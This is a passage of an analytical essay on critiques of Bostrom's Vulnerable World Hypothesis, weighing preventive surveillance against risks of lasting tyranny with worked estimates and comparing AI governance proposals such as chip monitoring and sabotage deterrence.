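He also argues that building the system in calm times could reduce the risk of totalitarianism, because a frightened government might otherwise build a worse one in a crisis. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system built in a panic has a 30 per cent chance of ending in tyranny, and one built calmly has a 4 per cent chance. If a crisis is 20 per cent likely, waiting carries a 6 per cent risk of tyranny, so building now is safer. If a crisis is less than about 13 per cent likely, waiting is safer. The calculation assumes that the calmly built system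 would keep its safeguards in a crisis. A panicking government might instead remove them, and it would then have a finished system to abuse.

### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is giving small groups more power to do harm. People claim this about guns, germs, planes and hacking, but he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. The most lethal weapons need large teams to support them.

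Kelly's claim is too strong. Andreas Lubitz killed 149 other people by himself, although he needed an airliner that many others had built. Sandberg's finding is harder to dismiss and gives good reason to doubt that a catastrophe is close.

The historical record is a weaker guide to inventions that nobody has made yet. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry. He said the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". A graph of the power of explosives up to 1944 would have supported him.

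Nielsen also imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers most fires. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they learned enough chemistry to light the sand, the flames might spread across the planet. Nothing in their past data would have shown the danger. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example shows that a world could be vulnerable without any visible trend, but not that ours is. The missing data that Hanson points to should therefore still lower our estimate of *N*.

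Hanson also objects that extreme cases are a bad basis for policy. The unlikely disasters that more government would prevent have to be weighed against the unlikely ones it would cause. Bostrom says little about the second kind because he thinks they are already well known. Hanson replies that a writer who looks for new benefits of strong government should also look for new dangers.

### Whether Bostrom recommends the Panopticon

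*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a state with total surveillance might not use it to prevent catastrophes. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country pays them because they benefit a small, organised group. Similarly, a government could stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics, and might even start one to keep its position. The essay also argues that surveillance is unnecessary because better vaccines and protective equipment could defeat an engineered disease. It recommends leaving most decisions about which technologies to develop to individuals and firms, because their mistakes are smaller and easier to correct.

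Bostrom's defenders reply that the critic has misread him, since he analyses the Panopticon without endorsing it and accepts that many dangers have other remedies. He uses "Type-1 vulnerability" to mean a technology with which a few willing people could devastate civilisation, so by definition vaccines and masks would fail to contain it in time.

The defenders are right about what Bostrom recommends, though his summary for policymakers encourages the misreading by stating that a general capacity to deal with such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The defenders' point about the definition helps him less. If a vulnerability is by definition something ordinary protection can't handle, it follows almost automatically that extraordinary measures are needed, and the open question is whether any real technology fits the definition.

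The critic's hope for antidotes also has a problem, which is that an attacker could act before enough people received them, even if the antidote and the dangerous technology appeared on the same day. A vaccine does not protect a population until most people have had it, while a dangerous technology may need only one user.

### Who would decide what counts as a threat

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would exercise this power. They study how governments use the language of security, typically by identifying something valuable, declaring that it faces destruction and demanding emergency measures to save it. When the valuable thing is "humanity", somebody has to speak for it, and Hobson and Corry fear that this would be a "global security elite" that belonged to the most powerful states and mistook those states' interests for everyone's.

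They also distinguish a threat from a risk. An army on the border is a threat, and the emergency ends when it leaves. A risk is a condition that might one day lead to harm, such as many people knowing some biology, and it may never go away. Emergency powers against risks could therefore spread to almost anything and have no natural end.

Bostrom can answer part of this, because the narrow capacity he wants would be used against mass murder, which hardly anyone defends. Ćirković, who has his own worries about surveillance, says that Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom and that Bostrom's measures would be proportional to the danger.

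But Bostrom also writes that the hypothesis does not require the authority to act by fully legitimate means. In theory, one superpower could prevent devastation by becoming dominant and imposing a solution in an emergency. He is not advocating this, but it is still very close to what Hobson and Corry fear, and cameras that can recognise a bomb-maker could also be used to identify protesters.

### A tyranny that lasts

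Totalitarian states have so far been short-lived. In Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan quotes his chapter for a book on global catastrophes, noting that Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years, that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China became freer after Mao. He asks whether this was inevitable or lucky. A totalitarian state needs successors who share its founder's beliefs. But as long as freer countries exist, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and foreign ideas weaken those leaders' faith in the system.

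Caplan considers any movement towards world government the great political danger, because such a government would have no rivals to fall behind. He also fears technology that makes it easier to choose loyal successors. In Econlib (2008) he guesses there is a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* expresses somewhat less concern, because a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate every source of change within it. A writer for The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, guessed that even if a world government already existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50%".

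Caplan's argument applies most strongly to policing on a world scale, because rival countries still exist if each country watches only its own citizens. Bostrom, however, argues that if one person could kill billions, no state could be allowed to opt out, even to protect privacy. Somebody would have to compel states that refused, and whoever could do that would have much of the power of a world government.

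Hanson demands that we weigh the dangers on both sides, which we can do with some arithmetic. Suppose that policing lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by *a* and raises the yearly chance of a lasting tyranny by *b*, and that the tyranny would be *k* times as bad as the catastrophe. Leaving aside other drawbacks, the policing is worthwhile if *a* is greater than *k* × *b*.

The value of *k* depends on the particular catastrophe and tyranny. Suppose the population stays at 8.2 billion, each person killed loses 40 years, and tyranny removes a tenth of the value of every year people live under it.

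| Catastrophe | Tyranny | How many times as bad the tyranny is (*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent of people die and the world recovers | Lasts 100 years | 1.7 |
| 15 per cent of people die and the world recovers | Lasts 1,000 years | 17 |
| Everyone dies | Lasts 1,000 years | 0.1 |

The last row counts the life that people would otherwise have lived over the same thousand years.

Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.4 per cent and policing removes three quarters of it, so *a* is 0.3 percentage points. Caplan's 5 per cent chance over a thousand years, spread evenly, is about 0.005 per cent a year. If worldwide policing multiplied that by ten, *b* would be about 0.05 points, roughly equivalent to a 10 per cent chance over two centuries. Then *a*/*b* is about six. The policing is worthwhile if it prevents extinction, or if it risks a tyranny of only a century. It is not worthwhile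 if it risks a thousand-year tyranny to prevent a catastrophe from which the world would recover. For policing to be worthwhile in that case, *b* would have to be below 0.018 points.

Nobody knows *a* or *b* to within a factor of ten, so the example can't settle the question, but it does show why people who agree on the facts can disagree about the Panopticon. Someone who mainly fears extinction can accept a considerable risk of tyranny, while someone who expects civilisation to recover from almost anything should accept very little.

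The result also depends on whether the state can dismantle the system once the danger ends. Suppose better vaccines end the danger after 20 years. Over that time, policing removes about six percentage points of catastrophe risk and adds about one point of tyranny risk. If the system stays in place for 200 years, it adds nearly ten points of tyranny risk, and *a*/*b* falls from six to about 0.6, which is too low to justify policing even for the mildest tyranny in the table.

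If surveillance creates some of the people it is meant to catch, as Ćirković suggests, *a* would be lower. In this example, *a* would fall from 0.3 points to 0.2 if attempts doubled, and attempts would have to quadruple to cancel the benefit. If policing stopped 99 per cent of attempts, they would have to rise a hundredfold, so the objection is most serious for surveillance that is oppressive but not very effective.

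### Between ordinary policing and the Panopticon

A state could watch only people with dangerous means. Watching Sotos's 180,000 capable people instead of the world's 8.2 billion would burden about 45,000 times fewer people. It would also be less useful to a tyrant, because cameras in biology laboratories would not help him find his political opponents. But if the number of capable people doubled every five years, this surveillance would cover everyone after about 77 years.

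Controls on equipment could slow this down. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines, and that amateur biologists might need licences. He would also screen laboratory workers, make it easier for them to report colleagues, and spend more on air filters and outbreak monitoring. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may work only for a while. Governments shouldn't rely on them forever, but they are still worth using because they require far less power over ordinary people than preventive policing does.

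*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, takes a similar approach to artificial intelligence, treating states and rogue actors differently. States would deter each other from seizing a dominant lead in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Terrorists have no such projects to lose, so the paper proposes keeping dangerous capabilities from them by tracking advanced chips and guarding the files that make up a trained model.

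Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this plan would require security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage the projects. They think both may be possible as long as training the best models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but they warn that this could change.

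Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that advanced AI could kill everyone. They compare four ways of governing AI and rate the danger from each. The table shows their ratings for misuse by malicious or careless people, for war, and for "lock-in", which includes a permanent authoritarian regime.

| Approach | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
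| Countries build the ability to halt dangerous AI work together, and then use it | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to control advanced AI | Low | High | High |
| Companies develop AI with few rules | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher favour the first approach mainly because they fear losing control of AI. But they rate the danger of lock-in at least as high under light regulation as under an international halt. If they are right, declining to control a dangerous technology is not enough to protect a society from tyranny, because whoever masters the technology first may become a tyrant.

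Barnett and Scher expect light regulation to lead to the open release of very capable models, which anyone could use, including people who want to make biological weapons. Some technologists would respond by developing defences faster, which is called defensive acceleration. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. They would instead have governments monitor the chips that train and run the most advanced AI, which would mean inspecting data centres rather than people. But their proposal is at an early stage and consists largely of about 400 research questions, including how much computing power governments would have to monitor after a halt. Chip controls would also do little about a dangerous model that people could already run on ordinary computers.

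### Keeping the watchers in line

Preventive policing can stop a person whom threats don't deter, but it still relies on deterring many others. Officials have to use their powers properly, laboratories and sellers have to report suspicious behaviour, and governments have to enforce the rules. The state can encourage all of them, but it also needs to threaten penalties for those who won't cooperate.

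Officials should be easier to deter than mass killers, because they have salaries, pensions and reputations to lose and computers can record every search they make. Even so, in 2013 the inspector general of America's National Security Agency listed 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused its surveillance powers. Several had spied on partners or former partners. Some cases came to light only because the person confessed, so detection was less likely than it should have been. Several of those responsible resigned before the agency could discipline them.

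Nielsen is not convinced that Bostrom's Panopticon would do more good than harm, but he thinks people should try to design surveillance that protects liberty. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the average citizen, yet technology companies have done much less harm. He proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave other freedoms alone. He sees plenty of room for improvement because most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight, have rarely shared the work among bodies with different motives, and have faced no competition. So far, his proposal is a goal without a design. The comparison with Apple also favors his case, since Apple can't arrest anyone and its customers can leave.

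Dividing the power among several bodies helps only if they are independent. Suppose five bodies must all approve before the state can use the system against its critics, and each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is one in 100,000. If one president can replace the heads of all five, that chance may be close to the chance that the president wants to use the system this way.

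A president who might use preventive policing against his opponents is the hardest official to deter, because he controls the people who would have to punish him. The threat of prosecution after he leaves office may discourage him, but if he does it anyway, the same threat gives him a reason to stay in power.
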